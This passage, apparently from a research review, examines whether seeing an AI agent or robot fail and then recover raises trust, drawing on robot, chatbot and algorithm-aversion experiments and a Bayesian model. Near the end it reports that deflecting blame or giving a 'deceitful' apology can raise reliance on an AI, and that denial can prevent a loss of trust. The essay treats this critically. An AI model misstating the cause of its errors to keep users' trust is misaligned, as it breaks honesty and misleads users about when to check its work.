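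For the paradox to occur, seeing the machine fix a failure must add a lot of trust. Suppose a clean run adds *G* points of trust, a failure removes *L*, and seeing the fix adds *F*. Trust changes by *G* after a clean run and by *F* − *L* after a visible recovery, so the paradox requires *F* to be greater than *G* + *L*. If a failure removes more trust than a clean run adds, the fix must add more than two clean runs would. For example, if a clean run adds 2 points and a failure removes 5, the fix must add more than 7.

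The calculation assumes that these effects are additive, but they may not be. Someone who expects every agent to make mistakes might lose little trust after seeing a mistake and learn a lot from seeing the agent fix it. The asymmetry makes a paradox harder to produce but does not rule it out.

Temporary faults seem to do less lasting harm. In an early study by Lee and Moray (1992), people ran a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice. After a passing fault, trust and performance fell, then quickly returned to normal but not above it. A persistent fault lowered trust but not performance, because people learned to work around it. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, the most recent events affected trust most, which fits the timing effect in the chatbot experiment. A recurring weakness in an AI agent is more like the persistent fault, even if the agent fixes each error.

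One machine's failures can also reduce trust in other machines. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) studied people supervising several automated systems and found that one inaccurate system led participants to check similar but independent systems more and trust them less. If people react to AI agents in the same way, a user who sees one agent fail may also doubt another that has made no errors.

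Some experiments that follow trust through several successes and failures have no group that sees only successes. Tsumura and Yamada (2023), in *Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure*, analysed ratings from 198 people who watched videos of an animated agent identifying animals. In each of five rounds, the agent was shown three images and got either all three right or all three wrong. Everyone saw some failures, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have trusted the agent more without them.

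Trust was more stable when the agent used gestures and comments on its own performance that were meant to convey empathy. Tsumura and Yamada regard this as a step towards appropriate trust, but that is doubtful because the agent's accuracy swung between 100% and 0% from round to round, and steadier trust does not track such swings any better. Steadier trust could be closer to the agent's average accuracy, or people may just have been paying less attention to its mistakes.

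### Robots that misbehave

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) tested whether a robot's errors change what people do as well as how much trust they report. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, 40 people visited a house where a home companion robot either worked correctly or behaved erratically. The robot then asked them to do some strange things, such as pour orange juice into a plant pot. People who had met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were not substantially less likely to do what it asked. Their compliance depended more on the request itself, including whether its effects could be undone.

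The questionnaire results are evidence against a paradox, but the participants' behaviour is harder to interpret. They may have complied because they were in an experiment and assumed that somebody had approved the requests. The same problem would affect any laboratory study that treats obedience to an AI agent as a sign of trust. Still, the experiment suggests that errors can lower trust without reducing reliance much. A vendor who looked only at whether people kept using a faulty agent could wrongly conclude that its errors hadn't reduced their trust.

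In *Analysis of Reactions towards Failures and Recovery Strategies for Autonomous Robots*, Brooks, Begum and Yanco (2016) asked people about scenarios involving robots such as a self-driving taxi. People reacted less negatively to a failure when the robot offered some way of making up for it. The finding compares recovery only with unrepaired failure, so it does not test whether people trust a robot that fails and recovers more than one that never fails. Some experiments find that people like a robot more when it makes mistakes, but liking is a separate measure from trust.

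### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists who study forecasting have found almost the opposite of the recovery paradox. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term *algorithm aversion* for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than a human forecaster.

In one experiment, participants and a statistical model predicted how well business students would do, using the same information from the students' applications. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. Before choosing, they saw how accurate the model's forecasts had been, how accurate their own had been, both, or neither. Those who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them.

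The experiment shows that people are less likely to choose an imperfect model after watching it perform than when they have seen nothing of its performance. It measured a choice with money at stake, which is a strength, but it doesn't directly test the paradox because it had no group that watched a machine succeed without failing. The participants also had no repair to judge, since a missed forecast can't be corrected afterwards.

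A common explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a machine's error stands out more than the same error by a person. People may also assume that a person can learn from a mistake while an algorithm will repeat it. Both ideas apply to agents, but the second could raise trust as well as lower it, because an agent that notices and fixes an error appears to do what people think algorithms cannot.

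Later work has narrowed the original claim. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants generally had not seen the algorithm make errors, so the results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. People can start out favourable to algorithms and become less favourable once they see mistakes.

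Prahl and Van Swol (2017) found in *Understanding algorithm aversion* that after receiving bad advice, people cut their use of a computer's advice more sharply than a human's. In *Watch me improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021) found that people relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, but relied less on the algorithm once they had become familiar with advisers that erred. The difference went away when the advisers visibly improved over time.

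That last result is probably the most encouraging for vendors of AI agents, because it suggests that people will forgive an algorithm that seems to learn. But it concerns improvement from one judgement to the next, whereas a visible recovery happens within a single task. Seeming to learn also removed a penalty for having erred, which does not show that people prefer an adviser that has erred to one that never has.

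### Experiments with language models

Modern AI agents can explain what went wrong and try another approach, so people may judge their errors differently from those of the machines described so far. The chatbot that Følstad and colleagues built matched each question to a list of known requests and then followed a script. The other machines were robots, forecasting models and simple decision aids. The 2026 experiment on expert advice does not show whether people judge modern agents' errors differently, because its AI corrected a human adviser.

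*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) compared trust in a failing partner with trust in a flawless one, but it tested language models rather than people. Four agents had to escape from a room by entering a four-part password, and each knew only one part. An agent could spend a coin to check another part itself. An agent that entered a wrong password died, and if no agent entered a password, one was eliminated at random. Three of the agents were copies of the model under test, and the fourth was a scripted partner whose answers Chen controlled.

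Chen measured trust by the number of checks, with fewer checks meaning more trust. The scripted partner was right in every game in one condition and wrong only in the first of eleven games in another. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

| Model | Partner never failed | Partner failed once, early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
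| GPT-5.1 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.69 | 5.17 |

Four of the six models checked more when the partner had failed once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked equally often in both conditions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked often in both but slightly less after a failure. That small difference is the only hint of a paradox, and it is weak evidence because Chen ran the condition without failures only five times for each model.

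The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the partner that had failed. When the same two failures were far apart, the share was 24%, about what an even split among the four parts would give. Chen suggests that two failures are easily summarised as "this partner is unreliable" only when they come in a row.

These results are weak evidence about how people judge agents. They also concern later success rather than repair, because the partner never corrected its wrong answer. The models judging the partner had to infer the error from conflicting answers or a teammate's death. But the method avoids a weakness of most of the human experiments above, because checking and misplaced trust both had drawbacks for the model, so its trust could be measured by what it was willing to leave unchecked.

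## Why do some people prefer the machine that makes a mistake?

In a few robot experiments, people liked or enjoyed a robot that made mistakes more than one that made none, or chose it over the other. Most of these experiments did not measure trust. In one that did, people preferred the robot that made mistakes but trusted it about as much as an error-free one.

### The robot that dropped an egg

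In *Believing in BERT* (Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2016), people made a pretend omelette with BERT2, a humanoid robot that handed them polystyrene eggs and then the salt. Each participant worked with three versions of the robot, in varying order, and then chose one for a job as kitchen assistant. One version was silent and made no errors. Another was silent but dropped an egg, then offered the next one on an open palm instead of releasing it into the participant's hand. The third could talk and change its facial expression. It asked whether participants were ready for each egg, and when it dropped one it looked sad, apologised and warned them it would try something different.

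The researchers recruited 23 people but used data from 21, because the robot malfunctioned too badly to finish the task with the other two. The table shows participants' choices and their average ratings out of 5.

| Robot | Chosen by | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, no error | 6 | 2.23 | 2.57 |
| Silent, drops an egg and tries again | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Expressive, drops an egg, apologises and tries again | 15 | 2.76 | 2.66 |

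Fifteen of the 21 participants chose the expressive robot over the error-free one, even though it took about 50% longer, or roughly two extra minutes. It also had trouble understanding speech in at least nine of the 21 runs, and one man had to say "yes" four times before it let go of the egg. The sample is small, however. If participants had been equally likely to choose either robot, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

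The expressive robot's lead in trust over the robot that made no mistake was only 0.09 points, which was not significant. In a 2016 press release, *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones*, the University of Bristol suggested that people trust a robot more if it is expressive, "even if it makes mistakes". That is true only in comparison with the silent robot that made the same mistake.

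The two silent robots provide a fairer test of the recovery paradox. They took about the same time and delivered the same number of eggs. The only difference was that one dropped an egg and tried again. It corrected its error within the same task, unlike the banking chatbot, which moved on to other tasks after it failed, so the comparison is between a visible recovery and no failure. Contrary to the paradox, participants had significantly less trust in the robot that recovered than in the one that made no mistake, by 0.57 points, or about half a standard deviation. However, its new way of handing over the egg startled almost everyone, because it could not warn them. A smoother correction might have reduced trust less.

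### Would the expressive robot have done better without the mistake?

The experiment can't show whether the mistake helped the expressive robot, because no version of BERT2 was both expressive and error-free. People who chose the expressive robot mostly gave its communication as the reason. One said that its speech "stopped me wondering what was happening next", and the speech would have been just as useful if the robot hadn't dropped an egg.

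The ratings allow a rough estimate of the missing robot's trust score. Among the robots that dropped an egg, the expressive one scored 0.66 points higher on trust. If expressiveness added as much to an error-free robot, that robot would score 3.23 (2.57 + 0.66), well above the 2.66 of the expressive robot that dropped an egg. The mistake could have raised trust only if expressiveness added less than 0.09 points to an error-free robot. The true score would probably be lower than 3.23, since some participants responded to the apology and the sad face, and an error-free robot would have no reason for either.

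The expressive robot was also the only one to ask, at the end, whether it had done well and got the job. At least nine participants seemed unsure how to answer. One told the robot yes but then chose the error-free robot in the questionnaire, and another wrote "emotional blackmail" on his notepad. One man thought the robot looked sad when he turned it down, although its face had not changed. Participants made their final choice on the questionnaire, where they could answer freely, so this awkwardness may not have affected the count of 15. But anyone who judged trust by their answers to the robot would have overestimated it.

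The setting may have mattered too. Two of the 15 said they might choose one of the silent robots for a work task, while one of the six who chose the error-free robot said the reverse.

An experiment with a different robot includes the combination missing from the BERT2 study. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied how people respond to Pepper, a humanoid robot, when it is expressive or motionless and when it does or does not make errors. A Drexel University press release, *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, describes the procedure. Fifty men each talked with Pepper while a hidden operator controlled it. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured and nodded, and for the other half it said the same things without moving. Each man had two error-free sessions, then one in which Pepper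 interrupted him, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its suggestions. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and counted how often the men changed a decision to match the robot's advice.

Trust in both versions of Pepper dropped sharply after the robot made mistakes, and its influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half. Expressiveness did not prevent this. However, the robot never repaired its errors, so the experiment only shows how people react to failure without recovery. The errors also came in the last session, when the men may have been tired or bored.

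In an article for Fortune (2026), the researchers argue that a motionless robot's error looks mechanical, while people judge the same error by an expressive robot more as they would judge a person's. Sensors on the men's foreheads showed more activity in brain regions used for thinking about other minds when the expressive robot erred, but not when the motionless one did. Among men who met the expressive robot, those with higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, trusted it less during its errors.

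The evidence for this idea is thin. The link from brain activity through oxytocin to trust comes from exploratory analyses of about 25 men, and further checks supported it only weakly. Pepper's errors were also social in both groups, such as interrupting. People might not see it as bad manners when an expressive robot drops an egg, especially if the robot apologises at once.

### Liking a faulty robot

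*To err is robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017) suggests that people can like a robot more for its errors even if it does not fix them. In the experiment, 45 people, mostly students, answered questions from a small humanoid robot called NAO and then built things with LEGO on its instructions. For 21 of them, the robot made eight planned errors in about 12 minutes. These included cutting people off, saying one sentence six times and telling them to throw LEGO blocks on the floor. Of the 19 people whose sessions were on video, 17 threw the blocks and the other two bent down and placed them on the floor.

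People who met the faulty robot gave it an average likability rating of 4.30 out of 5, against 3.93 for the flawless robot. They did not rate it as significantly more or less intelligent (3.33 against 3.23). The difference in likability was barely significant (p = .044) and would not have been if the researchers had corrected for making three such comparisons. Most participants had never used a robot before, and novelty may explain some of the appeal.

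Mirnig and colleagues did not measure trust, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the errors raised or lowered it. They suggest that the errors may not have affected ratings of the robot's intelligence because the errors had little to do with the task. A robot that pauses for 15 seconds can still give sensible LEGO instructions, but an AI agent that books a car when the user asked for quotes has failed at the task itself.

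In *Errare humanum est*, Ragni, Rudenko and colleagues (2016) tested errors that did concern the task. Their participants competed against a robot in reasoning and memory games. According to Mirnig and colleagues' summary of the study, people enjoyed the interaction more when the robot made errors, but they rated it as less competent, reliable and intelligent. They also performed worse themselves.

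Competition may explain some of the enjoyment, because an opponent that makes mistakes is easier to beat. In another study of people playing against a robot, described by the Norwegian university NTNU, players found it especially satisfying when the robot missed. An AI agent works for its user, so the user has no such reason to enjoy its mistakes.

### Does a blunder make a machine seem more human?

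Mirnig and colleagues attribute their result to the pratfall effect, which Aronson and colleagues described in 1966. In their experiment, people heard a quiz contestant spill coffee. The accident increased the appeal of a contestant who had answered nearly everything correctly, but reduced the appeal of a mediocre one. The proposed explanation is that very capable people can seem distant, and a blunder makes them seem more human.

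The robot experiments do not fit this explanation well. Participants rated the faulty NAO as slightly less human-like than the flawless one (1.97 against 2.33 out of 5, not a significant difference), when they should have rated it higher if the errors had made it seem more human. The flawless version did not seem exceptionally capable either. Its average intelligence rating was 3.23. Dropping an egg did not make the silent version of BERT2 more appealing, and nobody chose it. A simpler explanation for Mirnig and colleagues' result is that people find a robot stuck on the word "yellow" funny. Ten of the 21 people who met the faulty robot said something positive about its mistakes, and "funny" was one of the words they used.

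Even if the pratfall effect applies to machines, it concerns how much people like them. Spilling coffee doesn't affect how much a contestant knows, so it gives nobody a reason to expect better answers. A similar blunder by an AI agent might make users fonder of it and more patient with it, but it would not give them a reason to check its work less.

### Credit for trying

People may also give a machine credit for visible effort. They tend to think that someone who has improved has tried harder, and is more deserving, than someone who was always good. They sometimes judge robots similarly. Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, found that observers attributed more agency to a robot when its failure seemed to come from a lack of effort than when it seemed to come from a lack of ability.

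Four of the people who worked with BERT2 were impressed that it seemed to try to put things right. One man felt bad about refusing it the job because it "was trying to do its job", but that is sympathy, which is closer to liking than to trust. People trusted the silent robot less than the one that had nothing to correct, even though the silent robot made the same second attempt as the expressive one. Effort did not make up for the error when the robot could not explain what it was doing.

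Effort is a reason to trust people, because it shows motivation, and motivated people often do better next time. The same inference is weaker for an AI agent. If its software makes it retry after every failed step, a retry does not show that it will take more care with the next task. Users can reasonably give it credit for finishing the job, but they can infer little more from the effort.

### Signs of learning

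Evidence that a machine learns from its mistakes could raise trust as well as liking, because it gives people a reason to expect fewer errors. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports seven preregistered studies, which found that people tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. According to a summary in The Living Library, showing people that an algorithm had learned increased their trust in it.

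Berger and colleagues, whose experiment on advisers that improve came up earlier, measured the effect on reliance. They asked 452 people to forecast the number of calls to a call centre. After eight practice rounds, each person made a final forecast, saw an adviser's forecast and could then revise their own. The weight they gave to the advice was

(revised forecast − first forecast) / (adviser's forecast − first forecast).

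For example, someone who first estimates 5,000 calls, sees advice of 6,000 and changes their estimate to 5,600 gives the advice a weight of 60%. The table shows the average weight when the adviser was software.

| What people had seen of the software | Weight given to its advice |
|---|---|
| None of its forecasts | 74.6% |
| Eight forecasts with errors between 4.5% and 6.3% | 39.9% |
| Eight forecasts with errors falling from 12.0% to 4.5% | 63.6% |

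People gave much more weight to the software that improved, although it had been slightly less accurate than the other software on average and equally accurate in the last practice round. But they gave it no more weight than people gave to software whose errors they hadn't seen.

A rough calculation suggests that the extra reliance was not excessive. In a pretest with a similar task, people's own forecasts were wrong by 5.5% on average. If the person's and the software's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight to put on the software is approximately *p*²/(*p*² + *s*²), where *p* is the person's typical error and *s* is the software's. With *p* = 5.5% and *s* = 4.5%, the best weight is about 60%. People who had watched the software improve gave it close to that weight, while those who had watched it make steady errors relied on it too little.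 In this case, signs of learning seem to have reduced undertrust without causing much overtrust.

An experiment by Sun (2020) is a better test of the paradox because it included a group that saw no errors. In it, 476 people predicted the incomes of US residents and then chose between their own judgement and an algorithm's. People avoided the algorithm after seeing it err. Their trust was restored when both they and the algorithm could learn from their errors, which is a benefit but not the paradox.

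*No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems that had always performed well with ones that started lower and rose to the same level. People rated how strongly they would recommend each one for a job. The paper focused on whether improvement narrowed people's preference for humans over AI, and found that it did. Its results conflict on which kind of AI people preferred. On a 10-point scale, the improving AI scored nearly a point higher in an experiment that used performance graphs for several occupations, but nearly a point lower in one that used photographs of tattoos. In an experiment that used both, the difference was small and uncertain. People may expect further improvement when they see a rising line on a graph, but think mainly of what could go wrong when they see a photograph of a bad tattoo.

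In five studies with 1,167 participants, *Preventing algorithm aversion* found that people used algorithms more when the algorithms were labeled as "learning." A vendor could put such a label on an AI agent whether or not the agent improves.

A visible recovery can make a machine seem able to learn even when it has learned nothing. After the silent BERT2 dropped an egg and offered the next one on an open palm, one participant said that it "seemed to be able to learn to be better". The researchers had programmed both the drop and the new handover, and the robot would do the same with the next person. A user who watches an AI agent cancel a wrong booking and start again could easily make the same mistake. The agent has learned only if it keeps something from the episode, such as a note in its memory or a corrected instruction.

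## How much trust do apologies and explanations win back?

An agent that has learned nothing from a mistake can still apologise for it. In Pine's car rental story, the cancellation and the new quotes, not the apology, fixed the error. An agent could correct a booking without apologising, or apologise and leave the user to cancel it. Experiments on trust repair mostly test verbal responses without a fix, so they show the effect of the words alone.

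*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes four verbal strategies for repairing trust: apology, explanation, denial and promise. Some researchers also study compensation. The examples in the table are invented.

| Strategy | What it consists of | After the mistaken car booking |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | An expression of regret | "I'm sorry that I booked a car." |
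| Explanation | A reason for the failure | "I misread your request for quotes." |
| Denial | Rejecting the blame or shifting it | "The rental site caused this." |
| Promise | A commitment to do better | "I will ask before booking next time." |
| Compensation | Something to make up for the harm | A refund of the agent's fee |

Esterwood expects apologies to encourage forgiveness, explanations to inform, promises to turn attention from the past to the future, and denials, which rely largely on inaccurate information, to misinform. Real messages often combine these strategies. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology, including an explanation, an offer of repair and a promise. Two experiments on "apology" can therefore test quite different messages, which may be one reason results in this field conflict.

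### A small average effect

*Repairing Trust in Robots?*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Esterwood and Lionel Robert, combined 22 experiments with 3,763 participants. It compared robots that tried to repair trust after a failure with robots that made no attempt. Repair attempts helped, and apologies and explanations helped most, but the overall effect was small. Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

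The effect was still statistically significant, but in a sample of 3,763 people even a very small effect can be. If half of them had received a repair message and half had not, a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations would have been enough for significance in a simple analysis.

The meta-analysis can't show a recovery paradox, because everyone in the comparison had seen a robot fail. Words alone also seem unlikely to produce one. In the banking chatbot experiment, a breakdown on the last task lowered overall trust by about 1.3 standard deviations. A small effect, about 0.2 standard deviations, would win back roughly 15% of that loss. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different machines and questionnaires.

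Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) found a larger gain in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, which measured the same people's trust after a success, a failure and an apology. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks for a wall. The robot succeeded once, then failed, showed a sad face on a small screen, apologised and asked for a second chance. Average trust, out of 100, was 76.5 after the success, 57.0 after the failure and 65.6 after the apology. The apology won back 8.6 of the 19.5 points lost, or 44%. In a second task, where the robot counted bricks and reported the number, the apology won back 38% of the lost trust.

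The students had rated their trust in the robot at 65.3 before working with it. Relative to that starting point, trust recovered completely after the apology, but it was still 11 points lower than after the success. Even the 44% may overstate the apology's effect, because every student received one and there was no comparison group to show how much trust would have returned without it.

The questionnaire also mixed items about whether the robot was friendly or pleasant with items about whether it was reliable or met the needs of the task. After the apology in the brick delivery task, scores on the friendliness items returned to the high 70s, while scores on the competence items rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Part of the trust that the robot regained was closer to liking, which gives no reason to expect it to deliver bricks more reliably.

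Compensation may restore trust better than apologies or explanations. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) describes an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly let its partner down. Compensation was the most effective strategy for restoring trust and willingness to work with the robot again.

### Repeated mistakes

Apologies and explanations become less effective when the mistakes continue. Esterwood built a simulated warehouse in which a person and a robot process ten boxes together. The robot picks a box, and the person checks its serial number against a display before the robot puts it on the conveyor belt. A wrong box wastes time and makes it harder to score points. In one experiment, which had 240 participants according to the World Economic Forum (2023), the robot made three mistakes and responded with an apology, denial, explanation or promise.

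None of the four repairs fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. Denials did worst, and the other three had similar effects. The experiment measured trustworthiness only once, so it doesn't show how much each mistake lowered it. A related experiment measured trust after every mistake and found that the repairs made a significant difference only after the second mistake.

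Part of the problem may have been that the robot's errors came too close together for trust to recover between them, as *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out. An AI agent's user might see days of good results between two failures, but then some of the recovered trust would come from those results rather than from the apology or explanation.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, reports that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler repairs. An agent that promises never to err again will eventually break that promise. A narrower promise, such as to ask before every booking, is safer if the vendor changes the software to enforce it. Esterwood similarly advises that robots should master a task before they try to win back a person's trust in their ability to do it.

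### What helps a chatbot

*Can "AI" Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025) reports an experiment in which 357 people used a customer service chatbot in a simulated online shop. The chatbot either misunderstood them or failed to understand them. It then apologised, explained its decision, offered alternatives or asked the user for help. The first three raised trust compared with no repair, with no significant difference between the human-like strategies and the more technical ones. Asking the user for help did not raise trust.

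Repairs that the chatbot made itself worked better than repairs that needed the user's help. This is encouraging for agents that catch their own errors, since a user who has to explain the mistake does some of the work they delegated. But the comparison was again with a chatbot that failed and offered no repair, not with an error-free one.

TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* describes a later experiment by the same researchers, with 261 participants. Human-like and technical strategies restored stated trust about equally, but explanations led significantly more people to keep using the system, a difference that a questionnaire alone would have missed.

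Sen and Lee's experiment with the chatbot Drew shows that a correction can affect trust separately from its effect on belief. People's belief in the false health claim fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, whoever corrected it, but they rated Drew as more trustworthy and more expert only when it made the correction itself.

Sen and Lee also cite work by Bluvstein and colleagues that comes closer to a paradox: people saw agents that corrected their own errors as more humanlike and capable than error-free agents. Error-free agents are the right comparison, but neither rating measures trust. The kind of error also matters, because correcting a spelling mistake is little evidence that a chatbot can handle a refund.

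The other finding is that trust rose above its initial level when a system showed that it had improved, but not when it only apologized or made promises. This is a before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't establish a paradox either. It does suggest that people respond more to better performance than to apologies or promises, in which case the higher trust may be justified.

### Errors, choices and blame

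The content of an explanation matters as well as its presence. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), had 44 students play two missions in a military computer game. A virtual partner, either a robot or a human soldier, led the way and was supposed to detect explosives. In each mission, an explosive went off just ahead of them. In one, the partner said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and in the other it said it had chosen the fastest route because they were losing time.

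Students rated the partner's ability, its benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and its integrity, from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
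| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Admitting an error restored ratings of the partner's benevolence and integrity almost completely, but recovered only about 40% of the loss in its ability rating. Admitting that the act was deliberate lowered the benevolence rating further. The results were similar for the robot and the human soldier. Users may likewise forgive an AI agent that books a car because it misread a request for quotes, but not one that books it deliberately because prices were rising.

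The partial recovery in perceived ability is odd, because a weak sensor should lead people to expect more missed explosives. Some students seem to have blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. Kox and colleagues suggest that students may also have taken the admission of fault as a sign of self-awareness or an ability to learn. Every group received an explanation, so some of the rise may just reflect students getting over the shock.

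Blaming something else can work even better for a machine. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper, tested this in two experiments, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI. People received advice from an AI or a human expert on estimating weights or rating attractiveness. The adviser gave several accurate estimates, made a large error, and then either apologised in one of several ways or said nothing.

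People were less forgiving of the AI than of the human adviser. When the adviser erred and apologised, the weight people gave to its advice fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human, on a scale where 1 means adopting the advice completely. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly repair people's reliance on its advice or their confidence in it. But in the weight task, people relied on the AI more after it blamed an outside cause than after it blamed its own limitations, though their confidence in its advice showed no such effect.

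The two messages differed less than their labels suggest. The "internal" one said the tool did not yet support certain features in the image, and the "external" one said the information fed into the AI had not included similar images. Either way, the AI would probably do badly on the next image of that kind. If the external message led people to rely on the AI more, they were responding to what was blamed rather than to a difference in reliability.

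Other experiments favour accepting blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, 37 people judged agents that took the blame and apologised sincerely to be more intelligent, likeable and effective at recovering than agents that blamed others. How human-like the agent seems may explain some of the disagreement. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* compared human-like and machine-like agents that gave investment advice to 193 people. According to *Who's Sorry Now* (Fowler, Gill and colleagues, 2025), the pattern is that human-like agents do better when they accept blame and machine-like agents do better when they deflect it. People could see an AI agent that writes fluent, friendly messages as either human-like or machine-like.

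Denial produces similarly mixed results. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation, but in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) it repaired trust in a robot, as did a justification or a promise. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), people busy with another task could send a delivery robot out alone or steer it themselves. Long explanations were best at restoring trust after a failure, and denial was best at preventing a loss of trust. A successful denial therefore leaves people as trusting as they were before, even though the failure gave them evidence about the robot's reliability.

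### More trust without more reliability

An apology changes what the user thinks of an agent but not how often the agent errs. Whether this is harmful depends on how the user's trust compares with the agent's actual reliability. Suppose a user thinks an agent is right 85% of the time, lowers the estimate to 70% after a failure, and raises it to 78% after an apology. If the agent is actually right 80% of the time, the apology corrects most of an overreaction. If the agent is right only 65% of the time, the failure had brought the user's estimate within 5 points of the truth, and the apology widens the gap to 13 points. Both cases would look like successful repair in an experiment that recorded only the rise from 70% to 78%.

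People can see learning where there is none, as they did with the robot that dropped an egg. One of Sen and Lee's participants concluded from the scripted correction that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". Another said that knowing Drew could correct misinformation made them trust its statements more, but one planned correction is no evidence of how many other false statements Drew would leave uncorrected.

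Explanations can do more good than apologies because they can contain information about reliability. If an agent explains that it confused two airports with similar names, the user knows to check future requests involving those airports. Such an explanation should lower trust on some tasks and may reasonably raise it on others, but a single overall trust rating would hide both changes. The explanation also has to be true to be useful, and users can rarely check that.

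According to OwnYourAI, the paper on AI apologies allows that a "deceitful" apology, which blames an outside cause for an internal fault, might be acceptable in some situations, such as keeping the user of a navigation aid calm. The argument is weaker for an agent that someone uses repeatedly, because a false account of the cause also misleads them about when to check its work. A vendor could also test several wordings and keep whichever persuades the most users to continue, which would increase reliance without preventing any errors.

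## What should an observer conclude from seeing an agent recover?

A repair, unlike an apology, is evidence both for and against an agent's reliability. Someone who sees an agent book the wrong car and then cancel the booking learns that it makes such mistakes, which should lower their trust, and that it can fix them, which should raise it. A simple model can show which effect should be larger. The model is only illustrative, and it describes what people should conclude, whereas the experiments on robots and chatbots measured what people do conclude.

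Suppose an agent has an error rate *e* on a certain kind of task and a catch rate *c*, the share of its errors that it notices and fixes. It then delivers a wrong result at the rate

*f* = *e*(1 − *c*)

and its reliability is 1 − *f*. An agent that errs on 20% of tasks and catches three quarters of its errors delivers a wrong result 5% of the time. So does an agent that errs on 5% of tasks and catches nothing.

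A new user knows neither *e* nor *c*, so the model represents their beliefs about each with a Beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown proportion. A Beta(*a*, *b*) belief about *e* is roughly like having seen *a* errors in *a* + *b* tasks, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The user's belief about *c* is Beta(*α*, *β*), assumed to be independent of the belief about *e*.

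The user now watches *n* tasks, checks every result, and sees *k* errors, all of which the agent catches. Their belief about *e* becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*) and their belief about *c* becomes Beta(*α* + *k*, *β*). Multiplying the average of *e* by the average of 1 − *c* gives the expected rate of wrong results:

expected *f* = (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*) × *β*/(*α* + *β* + *k*)

A caught error increases the left-hand fraction and decreases the right-hand one. With *n* fixed, going from *k* to *k* + 1 caught errors lowers expected *f* exactly when

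(*a* + *k* + 1)(*α* + *β* + *k*) < (*a* + *k*)(*α* + *β* + *k* + 1)

which simplifies to *a* > *α* + *β*. A recovery should therefore raise trust above the no-failure level only if the user already expected errors and knew little about how the agent handles them. Since *k* drops out, a user for whom one recovery is good news should also welcome the next.

### Two users, ten tasks

A user who knows nothing about the agent has uniform beliefs about both its error rate and how often it catches its errors. Another user expects errors on about 20% of tasks, with a belief of Beta(4, 16), but knows nothing about how often the agent catches them. The table shows the rate of wrong results each user should expect.

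| Starting beliefs | Before any task | Ten tasks, no error | Ten tasks, one caught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform for *e* and *c* | 25% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Beta(4, 16) for *e*, uniform for *c* | 10% | 6.7% | 5.6% |

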